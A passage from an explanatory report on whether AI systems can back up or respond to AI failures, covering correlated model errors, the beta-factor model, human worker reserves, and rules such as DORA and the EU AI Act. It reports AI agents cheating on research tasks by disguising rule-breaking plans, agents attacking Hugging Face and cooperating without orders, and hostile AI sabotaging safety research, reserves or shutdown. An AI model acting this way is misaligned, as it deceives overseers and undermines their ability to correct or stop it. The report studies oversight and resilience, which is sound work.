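The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. The comparison shows that agents can search through many methods cheaply, but it is not a fair test of whether agents or people are better at research.

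Another experiment comes closer to Shulman's prediction, because a weaker AI system tried to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This is impressive for so little work, although the test covered only the ten problems Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

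Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in a few it disguised a plan that broke the rules. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating. The true rate may be higher, because a model could overlook the same tricks that it uses.

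Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute raise a more general objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They worry about research questions that have no clear test. Researchers can't safely give a very capable AI system the chance to cause a disaster to find out whether it is dangerous, so they have to judge from indirect evidence. People are bad at noticing some of the mistakes in such judgements. If AI is trained to produce research that people approve of, the mistakes that remain may be mainly the ones people miss.

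Combining the evidence is also difficult. If five independent studies each have a 20% chance of missing a danger, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If all five rely on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be close to 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written studies to share more assumptions than human ones, because copies of one model may have written them all. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but a company that wrongly judges an AI system safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

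Chen and colleagues largely accept this objection and say that their results may not apply to research without clear tests. AI systems that do research could therefore be very useful after a familiar failure, such as a model that has started to deceive its users in ways that existing tests can detect. There is much less reason to rely on them for a new kind of failure that nobody knows how to measure.

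### When the responders may fail too

AI systems can help respond to an AI failure only if they still work after the first system has failed. For example, if a fault is confined to a grid company's AI switching software, other AI systems can help engineers find the fault, check the repair and decide which districts to reconnect first.

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company was able to use GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, to analyse what they had done. But Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it, so it could not deliberately choose a different one. It advises other companies to prepare for attacks by selecting and testing a model that they can run on their own computers.

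Whatever disables the switching software might also disable all of the company's AI responders, however many it has. This could happen if they all use the same model or data centre, or if they have learned the same false information.

AI responders could also side with the failing system. Bowkis and colleagues consider the possibility that an AI system with hidden goals could sabotage the research meant to make its successor safe. OpenAI's agents had already cooperated in the July attack without orders. Adding responders that side with the failing system would make an emergency worse. If loyal responders would prevent $100 billion of damage and disloyal ones would add $900 billion, the company should use them only if the chance of disloyalty is below 10%.

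### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers use the *beta-factor model* to estimate how much a shared cause weakens a set of backups. Let *Q* be the probability that one system fails, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting all the systems. The probability that all *n* systems fail is then approximately

*P* = β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]^*n*

The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure, and the second is the chance that every system fails separately. Suppose each of the grid company's AI systems has a 1% chance of failing during a heatwave, and 10% of failures have a shared cause.

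| Number of AI systems | Chance that all fail if failures are independent | Chance that all fail if 10% have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 |

With three systems, the shared cause makes total failure about a thousand times more likely than if the systems failed independently. Adding a fourth system barely helps, because it reduces only the risk that all the systems fail independently, which is already less than one in a million. The risk from the shared cause stays at 0.1% however many systems the company buys. Reducing β, the share of failures that come from a shared cause, from 10% to 1% would lower the overall risk to about 0.01%.

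The company needs its backups only after the main system has failed. When that happens, there is a 10% chance that the failure has a shared cause and none of the AI backups will work. A manager who thinks of each backup as 99% reliable would expect a 1% chance that it fails in the emergency, when the actual chance is at least 10%.

The model simplifies by assuming that a shared cause disables every system. A real flaw might disable only two out of three, in which case a fourth would be more useful than the table suggests. Nobody has measured β for AI systems that run essential services, so the 10% is illustrative.

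### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often hundreds of models gave the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a group of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% of the time. In another group of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

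Models from the same company tended to agree more on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since two accurate models that both gave the right answer would be marked as sharing an error. If the pattern is real, AI systems may become worse backups for one another as they improve. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) finds something similar for AI agents in financial markets, where two capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company.

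Shared errors limit the benefit of asking several models and following the majority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 models were wrong on about one question in 60 (1.6%). If their errors had been independent, even models that were each wrong half the time would all have been wrong on only about one question in 33,000 (0.5¹⁵).

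Running more copies of one model helps even less. A standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that *N* correlated ones are worth is

*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured ρ at 0.68 for copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A million copies would be worth less than 1.5. The thousand AI responders that a grid company could start during a blackout would therefore provide a lot of labour but hardly any independent judgement.

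Models from different companies also make closely correlated errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how much the models share flaws, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something very unlikely happens.

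People also make the same mistakes as one another. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked programmers to separately write 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a recent repetition with 48 AI-written versions, which also often failed together. It also describes a study in which a majority vote of five AI-written programs gave less than half the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed. AI's shared errors are therefore a serious problem for backups, but the evidence does not show that a team of people would always be more independent.

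These studies measure how often models give the same wrong answer on a test. β depends on how often AI systems stop working or act dangerously for the same reason, so none of them measures it. The studies are still good evidence against assuming that AI systems will fail independently just because they come from different companies.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 80% of the market for the general-purpose models that other companies build their products on. It adds that most developers keep a backup with another supplier, which protects them if one has an outage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one widely used model could affect healthcare, finance and education at the same time, and that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities.

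### Backups that fail for different reasons

Buying models from separate companies is still worthwhile, but the number of companies is a poor measure of how independent the models are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how similarly the models behave and checking whether that similarity predicts the failures that matter. The grid company could give each candidate model the same records of past faults and choose a backup that makes different mistakes from its main system.

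The AI systems would also need different information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that unrelated models can fail together if they rely on the same data or tools. Three AI systems that read the same broken voltage sensor may all recommend the same dangerous action.

For dangerous actions, the company could also replace the majority vote with a safer rule of pausing whenever any model objects. On the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, so the majority vote overruled some correct answers. But the new rule would cause many false alarms. If each of 15 models independently objected to 5% of harmless actions, the company would pause about 54% of them (1 − 0.95¹⁵). People would have to decide which objections were right, so the rule works only if the company keeps some staff who understand the network.

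A simple device can be a better backup than a second advanced AI system, even if it is less reliable overall. In the example above, an AI backup fails in about 11% of the cases where the main system has failed. A rule-based controller that fails 5% of the time for unrelated reasons would fail in only 5% of those cases. Adding it to the three AI systems would reduce the chance of total failure from about one in 1,000 to one in 20,000. The controller could not run the grid as efficiently. A hostile AI system might also tamper with it in advance, so the company should keep it off the network and, where possible, use a mechanical switch for the most important functions.

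Narrow tools limit the damage from a disloyal responder. A tool that can propose a software patch but cannot install it is much less dangerous than an agent that controls every computer in the company. In the earlier example, suppose such limits halved the benefit of loyal responders to $50 billion and reduced the possible harm from disloyal ones to $50 billion. Using AI responders would then be worthwhile if the chance of disloyalty was below 50%, instead of 10%. But a narrow tool may run on the same general model as the system that failed, and so could have the same flaw. Someone also has to check and install what it proposes.

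### Whether AI can make up for lost responders

AI responders are most likely to make up for the loss of human ones when the failure is limited to one system, existing tests can detect the fault, and the responders already have the access and computing power they need. Enough people also have to remain to approve and carry out repairs, particularly physical ones, since AI's good results so far are almost entirely in software. Under these conditions, AI may well do better than the people it replaced. For example, few security teams could have analysed the attack on Hugging Face in hours without AI.

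The case for using AI systems to respond to AI failures is much weaker if many AI systems share a flaw or if the responding systems might be hostile. Adding more AI then does little to reduce the risk and may increase it. A power company, for example, needs a backup that can't fail for the same reasons, such as a simple controller or people who can run the grid by hand.

People who get their understanding of the problem from AI are not an independent check on the AI, and a company that treats them as one is counting the same opinion twice. The mammography experiment showed that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced specialists. Asking a different chatbot may not help much either, because the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were closely correlated.

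Operators can still use AI without losing all their independence. A grid operator could look at the original sensor readings and write down her own diagnosis before she opens the AI's report. If her diagnosis differed from the AI's, the company would know to investigate.

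## Human reserves, practice requirements and fallback rules

Spare controllers, manual switches and operators who can work without AI cost money even when nothing goes wrong. One of the main objections to the case against replacing workers is that capable institutions will pay for these backups anyway. Companies plan for breakdowns, regulators set minimum standards and governments keep stockpiles, so society would probably keep essential workers too.

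### The case for capable institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an influential version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and expect it to change society gradually. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new models, developing useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Models can improve quickly while products spread slowly. In a slide presentation of the argument, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the effects to unfold over decades. On catastrophic risks, he concludes that "we have work to do but we're on track".

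Slow change would give institutions time to respond. If a country's grid companies automate their control rooms one at a time over 20 years, regulators can learn from the first bad outage while most companies still have operators. *AI as Normal Technology* also predicts that people will spend a growing share of their work controlling AI, which would keep them working with the systems that might fail. It proposes resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the main defence against catastrophe.

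*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what such preparation could include. It begins with the falling cost of building AI. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later one company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations become able to build powerful models, governments will find it harder to control who has them, so society also has to limit the harm the models cause.

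It can do this at three points. *Avoidance* makes a harmful use of AI harder or less attractive, *defence* stops that use from causing initial harm, and *remedy* limits the damage that follows. If terrorists used AI to attack a power grid, better detection of intruders would count as avoidance, AI-assisted cybersecurity as defence, and duplicate equipment and rapid repair plans as remedy.

Human reserves are mostly a form of remedy. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing harm while holding fixed which AI capabilities exist and how they spread. This simplification works well for election manipulation but less well for replacing workers, because the spread of AI through a grid company can remove the crews and operators that its repair plan relies on. The company would have to recheck the plan at each new stage of automation.

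Institutions sometimes restore a skill before they need it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning had made it look obsolete. It resumed teaching it in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. Other institutions, including the US Merchant Marine Academy, had kept teaching it, so the Navy did not have to rediscover the skill.

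Slow change is only partly reassuring. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an internet forum, argues that AI could arrive gradually and still differ fundamentally from earlier technologies. People whose job is to control AI may also stop practising the task itself, like the operator who only approves switching plans. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, but backups are mainly for worse outcomes.

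Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that governments are using the time well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they call the American record on resilience underwhelming. Resilience requires legislators to fund it, agencies to share warnings, and hospitals, schools and power companies to act on those warnings. They think decades of added procedure have left the federal government bad at this kind of coordination. They still prefer resilience to strict limits on AI, which they expect to fail once powerful models become cheap. Their essay makes a good case for resilience but gives little reason to expect that governments will build it.

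### A reserve of critical workers

RAND has proposed a reserve of critical workers in public services and private companies to preserve human capacity. The programme would fund training places, pay experienced workers to stay, and write down procedures. It would also maintain a pool of people who recertify periodically and take part in drills, much as the National Guard does in peacetime. Organisations would need a human-led fallback procedure for every critical system they automate.

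To choose the roles, RAND would start from the US government's 55 National Critical Functions. States and cities could run pilots without waiting for a national programme. Officials would collect the existing documentation for a function, map its steps and identify the skills each step requires. They could then decide which training to protect.

The government's list includes functions as broad as providing housing and enforcing the law, so it still leaves many roles to choose from. RAND does not explain how to rank them. Asking how soon people would come to harm if nobody did the work, and how long it takes to train someone new, would probably exclude most jobs. A shortage of grid dispatchers could endanger hospital patients within days, and a dispatcher may need more than a year of training. If a city's parking-permit software fails, the city can train clerks before anyone gets hurt.

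### How many people, and at what cost

RAND gives no figures for the size or cost of the reserve, but a hypothetical example gives a rough idea of its size. Suppose the grid company must staff ten control-room posts around the clock, which takes 1,680 hours of work a week. If each operator works about 34 hours a week after allowing for holidays, illness and training, the company needs about 50 people.

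Some reservists will not be available or good enough. If 80% pass recertification and the company can reach 70% of those in an emergency, it needs

50 / (0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 90 members.

A reserve of 90 members would provide 50 responders only on average. About 72 of them would hold a current certificate, and if each of those can be reached 70% of the time, there is roughly a 40% chance that fewer than 50 answer. With 100 members, that chance falls to about 6%.

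This assumes that members are unreachable for unrelated reasons. If the blackout disables the mobile network, the company may reach almost nobody, and if the only call-up list is on the failed system, it won't know whom to call. A reserve can fail from a common cause, just as a set of AI backups can. Printed lists and an agreed place to report to would cheaply remove some of these shared causes.

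The right reserve size also depends on how long the AI is unavailable. Twenty people working 12-hour shifts can cover ten posts for a few days, so a reserve of 36 would be enough for a short outage. The company needs 90 people if the AI may be off for weeks, for example because researchers have found a dangerous flaw in its underlying model.

On the National Guard's traditional schedule of one weekend a month and two weeks a year, each member would train for about 39 days annually. Ninety members would train for about 3,500 days in total, equivalent to 16 full-time jobs. At $120,000 per job, the reserve would cost $1.9 million a year, plus instructors and a simulator, compared with $6 million for 50 permanent operators.

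The reserve is cheap at first because the company can recruit people it has already trained. If members serve for ten years on average, nine leave each year. Once there are no more former operators to recruit, the company has to train nine beginners a year in a job that nobody does any more. At 18 months of full-time training each, this would add another $1.6 million a year. A budget based on the early years would be far too low later on.

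### Staying competent without daily work

A reserve also has to keep its members good at work they rarely do. RAND does not specify how often they should recertify. The older experiments that Arthur and colleagues pooled found large losses of skill after a year without practice, especially on cognitive tasks. An annual refresher is therefore probably too infrequent for work such as planning the order in which to reconnect districts.

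North American grid standards already require operators to train every year in restoring power after a blackout. Field crews with special switching tasks need only two hours of such training every two years. That may be enough for people who work on the network every day, but reservists would not have that daily practice.

Simulators let people practise disasters that nobody would risk on a real network. But they contain only the faults their designers thought of, and people training on them won't discover that the real manual switches have rusted. The grid company could therefore run its control room by hand on some days as well. With three shifts of ten people, one manual day a month would provide 360 shifts a year, or four for each of 90 reservists. Giving each of them one shift a month would take 36 manual days a year, about one day in ten. A larger reserve is easier to call up in an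 emergency, but with the same number of manual days, each member gets less real practice.

Manual days are also riskier if people make more mistakes than the software. The company could limit the risk by choosing mild days with low demand and keeping the AI ready to take over. Such days would prepare staff poorly for a heatwave, so they would still need simulator training. In Park and colleagues' model, working without AI a fifth of the time slowed the loss of skill but did not prevent it.

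Reservists who work in related jobs would probably keep more of their skills. Engineers who plan maintenance or teach new technicians already use much of what a grid operator needs to know. The company could give them regular shifts on manual days instead of relying mainly on people who left the industry years ago.

### Existing rules on practice and fallbacks

Airlines have long asked pilots to practise what machines usually do. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. The alert was only advice, and the binding American rules are narrower. Airline pilots must make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days, and since 2019 their simulator training has had to include some manoeuvres flown by hand, such as flying without reliable airspeed readings.

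Company policy can discourage practice. After an Asiana Airlines jet crashed at San Francisco in July 2013, American investigators found that the airline emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights.

It is hard to tell how far airlines follow the FAA's advice. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. A regulator that wants people to practise therefore has to collect records of how often they do, as well as recommend practice. Airliners already record when the autopilot is on, so airlines could supply these records at little cost.

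The European Union (EU) has stricter rules on financial companies' dependence on technology suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. If a technology supplier supports a critical function, the company must have a documented and tested exit plan for moving the work to another supplier or bringing it in-house. Companies must also test their continuity plans at least once a year. The law covers AI that a bank buys as a digital service.

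There is little public evidence on whether these exit plans would work. In 2024 European supervisors ran a trial of a simpler duty, in which companies submitted registers of their technology suppliers. Only 6.5% of the registers passed every data check, although half of the others failed fewer than five of the 116 checks. Companies may have improved since the law took effect, but a bank without an accurate list of its suppliers is unlikely to have a reliable plan for leaving them.

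DORA also does not require a bank to keep anyone who can do the work without AI. A bank could plan to replace one company's model with another's, which would help if the first supplier went bankrupt but not if both models had the same flaw.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is closer to a general rule about human capacity. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. Designers of these systems must make it possible for people to understand the systems' limits, override their decisions, stop them safely and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

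For grid software, these duties were due to begin in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that a new law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. There is therefore no compliance record yet.

Article 14 is mainly about supervising and stopping AI, and an operator may be able to stop a system without being able to take over its work. However, the article requires that a system halt in a "safe state". If the software that controls a power grid's switches stops and leaves a city without power, it has arguably not halted in a safe state. If regulators read the phrase this way, grid companies would need a working fallback as well as a stop button.

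### A ban on dependencies that prevent shutdown

Carlucci and colleagues propose a more direct rule in their safety analysis of a generic AI company. They identify a hazard in which an AI system becomes so entangled with other systems that people can no longer safely shut it down or return to an earlier version. From this they derive the requirement that an organisation must never deploy AI in a way that creates such dependencies.

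If a dependency appears anyway, the organisation must detect it and restore its ability to shut down the AI before the AI takes another action that affects safety. If harm has already occurred, people must isolate the AI by other means, such as cutting its network connection or cancelling its access credentials, and redesign the deployment before using it again.

The duty to detect new dependencies is the most useful part, because safeguards can weaken through many small decisions that each seem reasonable. A grid company might cancel one drill during a busy month, put off repairing some manual switches, and fail to replace an experienced operator who leaves. A regulator that approved the system five years earlier would miss all of this unless it checked again.

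The analysis also lists ways a shutdown can fail even when someone gives the right order. The shutdown may require the AI's cooperation, or programs the AI has started may keep running after it stops. Stopping it halfway through a task can also cause damage. If the grid software were moving a hospital from one power line to another, a badly timed command could leave the hospital connected to neither. Drills should therefore include shutdowns partway through a task.

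Carlucci and colleagues wrote the requirement for AI coding agents inside an AI company, so applying it to power or freight extends their work. They did not rank the hazards, and they had no access to the operating data needed to confirm whether the hazards occur in practice.

The word "prevent" would also be hard to apply. In the earlier freight example, officials could stop the AI at any time, but stopping it would cost $200 billion. A regulator could make the requirement precise by setting a level of service. For instance, the grid company might have to supply hospitals, waterworks and 60% of other customers for 30 days without its AI, and demonstrate this for one day each year.

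A complete ban might still be too strict. Pilots of many modern airliners would have only rudimentary control if every flight-control computer were off. Regulators accept this because the aircraft have several of these computers, often of different designs, which back one another up. They might reasonably accept a similar arrangement for AI where the backups are independent. Independence is much harder to establish for AI models, whose errors often coincide, than for small programs that engineers can analyse completely.

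### Who pays for spare capacity

Suppose the grid company's reserve costs $2 million a year. The company expects a serious AI outage once in 20 years, which would cost it $10 million and its customers $200 million. The reserve would prevent 80% of those losses.

| Who bears the loss | Loss in one outage | Average yearly saving from the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| The company alone | $10 million | $0.4 million |
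| The company, if it must compensate customers for a quarter of their losses | $60 million | $2.4 million |
| The company and its customers together | $210 million | $8.4 million |

Without compensation, the company saves money by abolishing the reserve, although society would lose more than four times what the reserve costs. Making the company liable for a quarter of its customers' losses would be enough to change its decision. Liability would work only if the company could afford to pay, since a firm that expects to go bankrupt in a disaster has little reason to prepare for one.

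Jackson replies, as mentioned earlier, that handling AI accidents well can be a competitive advantage. In his illustration, a rival starts later than the leader but suffers 5% less damage from them. Let *B* be the yearly benefit of AI, *C* the leader's yearly accident costs and *T* its head start in years. The rival catches up

*t* = *T*(*B* − 0.95*C*) / (0.05*C*)

years after the leader began. Jackson gives no numbers for *B* and *C*, but some invented ones show how much the result depends on them. With a benefit of 100 a year and a head start of five years:

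| Yearly accident costs | Leader's yearly gain | Rival's yearly gain | Time until the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 405 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 105 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | About 10 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the day it starts |

Competition therefore strongly rewards resilience only when accidents cancel out nearly all the benefit of AI. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when accidents are mild, but that is when companies will decide whether to keep their operators. His illustration also does not subtract the cost of keeping them. A company that waited until accidents were frequent would have to rebuild a workforce it had already lost.

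He also describes a "weakest-link problem", which arose in debates about protecting infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A company may not bother to protect itself if a careless supplier could bring it down anyway. This is a strong argument against relying on companies to invest in prevention, but it applies less to fallbacks, because trained operators help the grid company whether the fault began in its own software or a supplier's. Jackson makes the related point that most resilience measures work even when nobody knows who or what caused the incident.

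Insurers could give companies another reason to prepare by charging less to those with a tested fallback. But insurers need to estimate how often AI will fail and how much damage the failures will do. After 2001 there was considerable concern that insurers would stop covering terrorism because they could not estimate the risk, and Jackson sees similar uncertainty about AI. Governments may therefore have to require fallbacks or pay for some of them, at least until insurers have enough data to set prices.

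Many companies appear to have done little so far. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies using AI reported mature rules for governing autonomous agents. TechRadar's *How to build enterprise resilience in the face of growing AI risk* warns that businesses may have no manual fallback when an AI process fails. Its author works for a company that sells resilience software and gives no figures for how common this is.

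### What each measure protects against

Most of these proposals are designed for ordinary breakdowns, and whether they would help against a hostile AI system is a separate question. Jackson explicitly sets aside scenarios as extreme as human extinction, and DORA covers suppliers that fail or perform badly.

| Measure | Against an AI fault | Against an attempted takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Human reserve with working manual controls | Strong help, especially in a long outage | Helps recovery if the AI has not disabled the controls or the call-up system |
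| Regular manual days | Keep skills alive and reveal missing equipment | Some help, because people still know how to work without the AI |
| Exit plan that uses another AI supplier | Helps if the fault affects one supplier | Little help if the other supplier's AI is also hostile |
| Human oversight with a stop button | Helps if the overseer understands the task and has a fallback | Helps early, before the AI can avoid or disable the button |
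| Ban on dependencies that prevent shutdown | Strong help if the organisation tests it | Helps while the AI runs only where people can isolate it |
| Untested plan, or an overseer who cannot do the work | Almost none | Almost none |

The measures in the last row could do harm, because managers who believe they have a fallback may automate more. A company can also unintentionally lose its fallback while still complying with a rule. It might write a good plan and appoint a skilled overseer, but ten years later the plan may no longer match the equipment and the overseer may have lost their skills through lack of practice.

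Unlike a software fault, a hostile AI system could plan to undermine the human reserve. It could delete the call-up list, send reservists false instructions or alter the simulator so that they learn the wrong procedure. The grid company can make such sabotage harder by keeping the list on paper, using radios that do not depend on its main network and having experienced operators check the simulator against the real grid. These precautions are cheap, but a plan written only for breakdowns would probably omit them.

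RAND's proposal for a reserve addresses the loss of skill but does almost nothing about the loss of bargaining power, even if the reserve is well protected. Reservists can restart a power station after a crisis, but they cannot stop one by going on strike, because they do not normally run it.

This matters most for soldiers and police, whose refusal can stop a coup. The AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes, DORA covers only finance, and RAND's examples are dispatchers, water-treatment operators and clinicians. A rule meant to preserve soldiers' power to refuse would have to keep people in the units that carry and control weapons, because former soldiers on a reserve list can refuse an unlawful order only if their commanders need to call them up.
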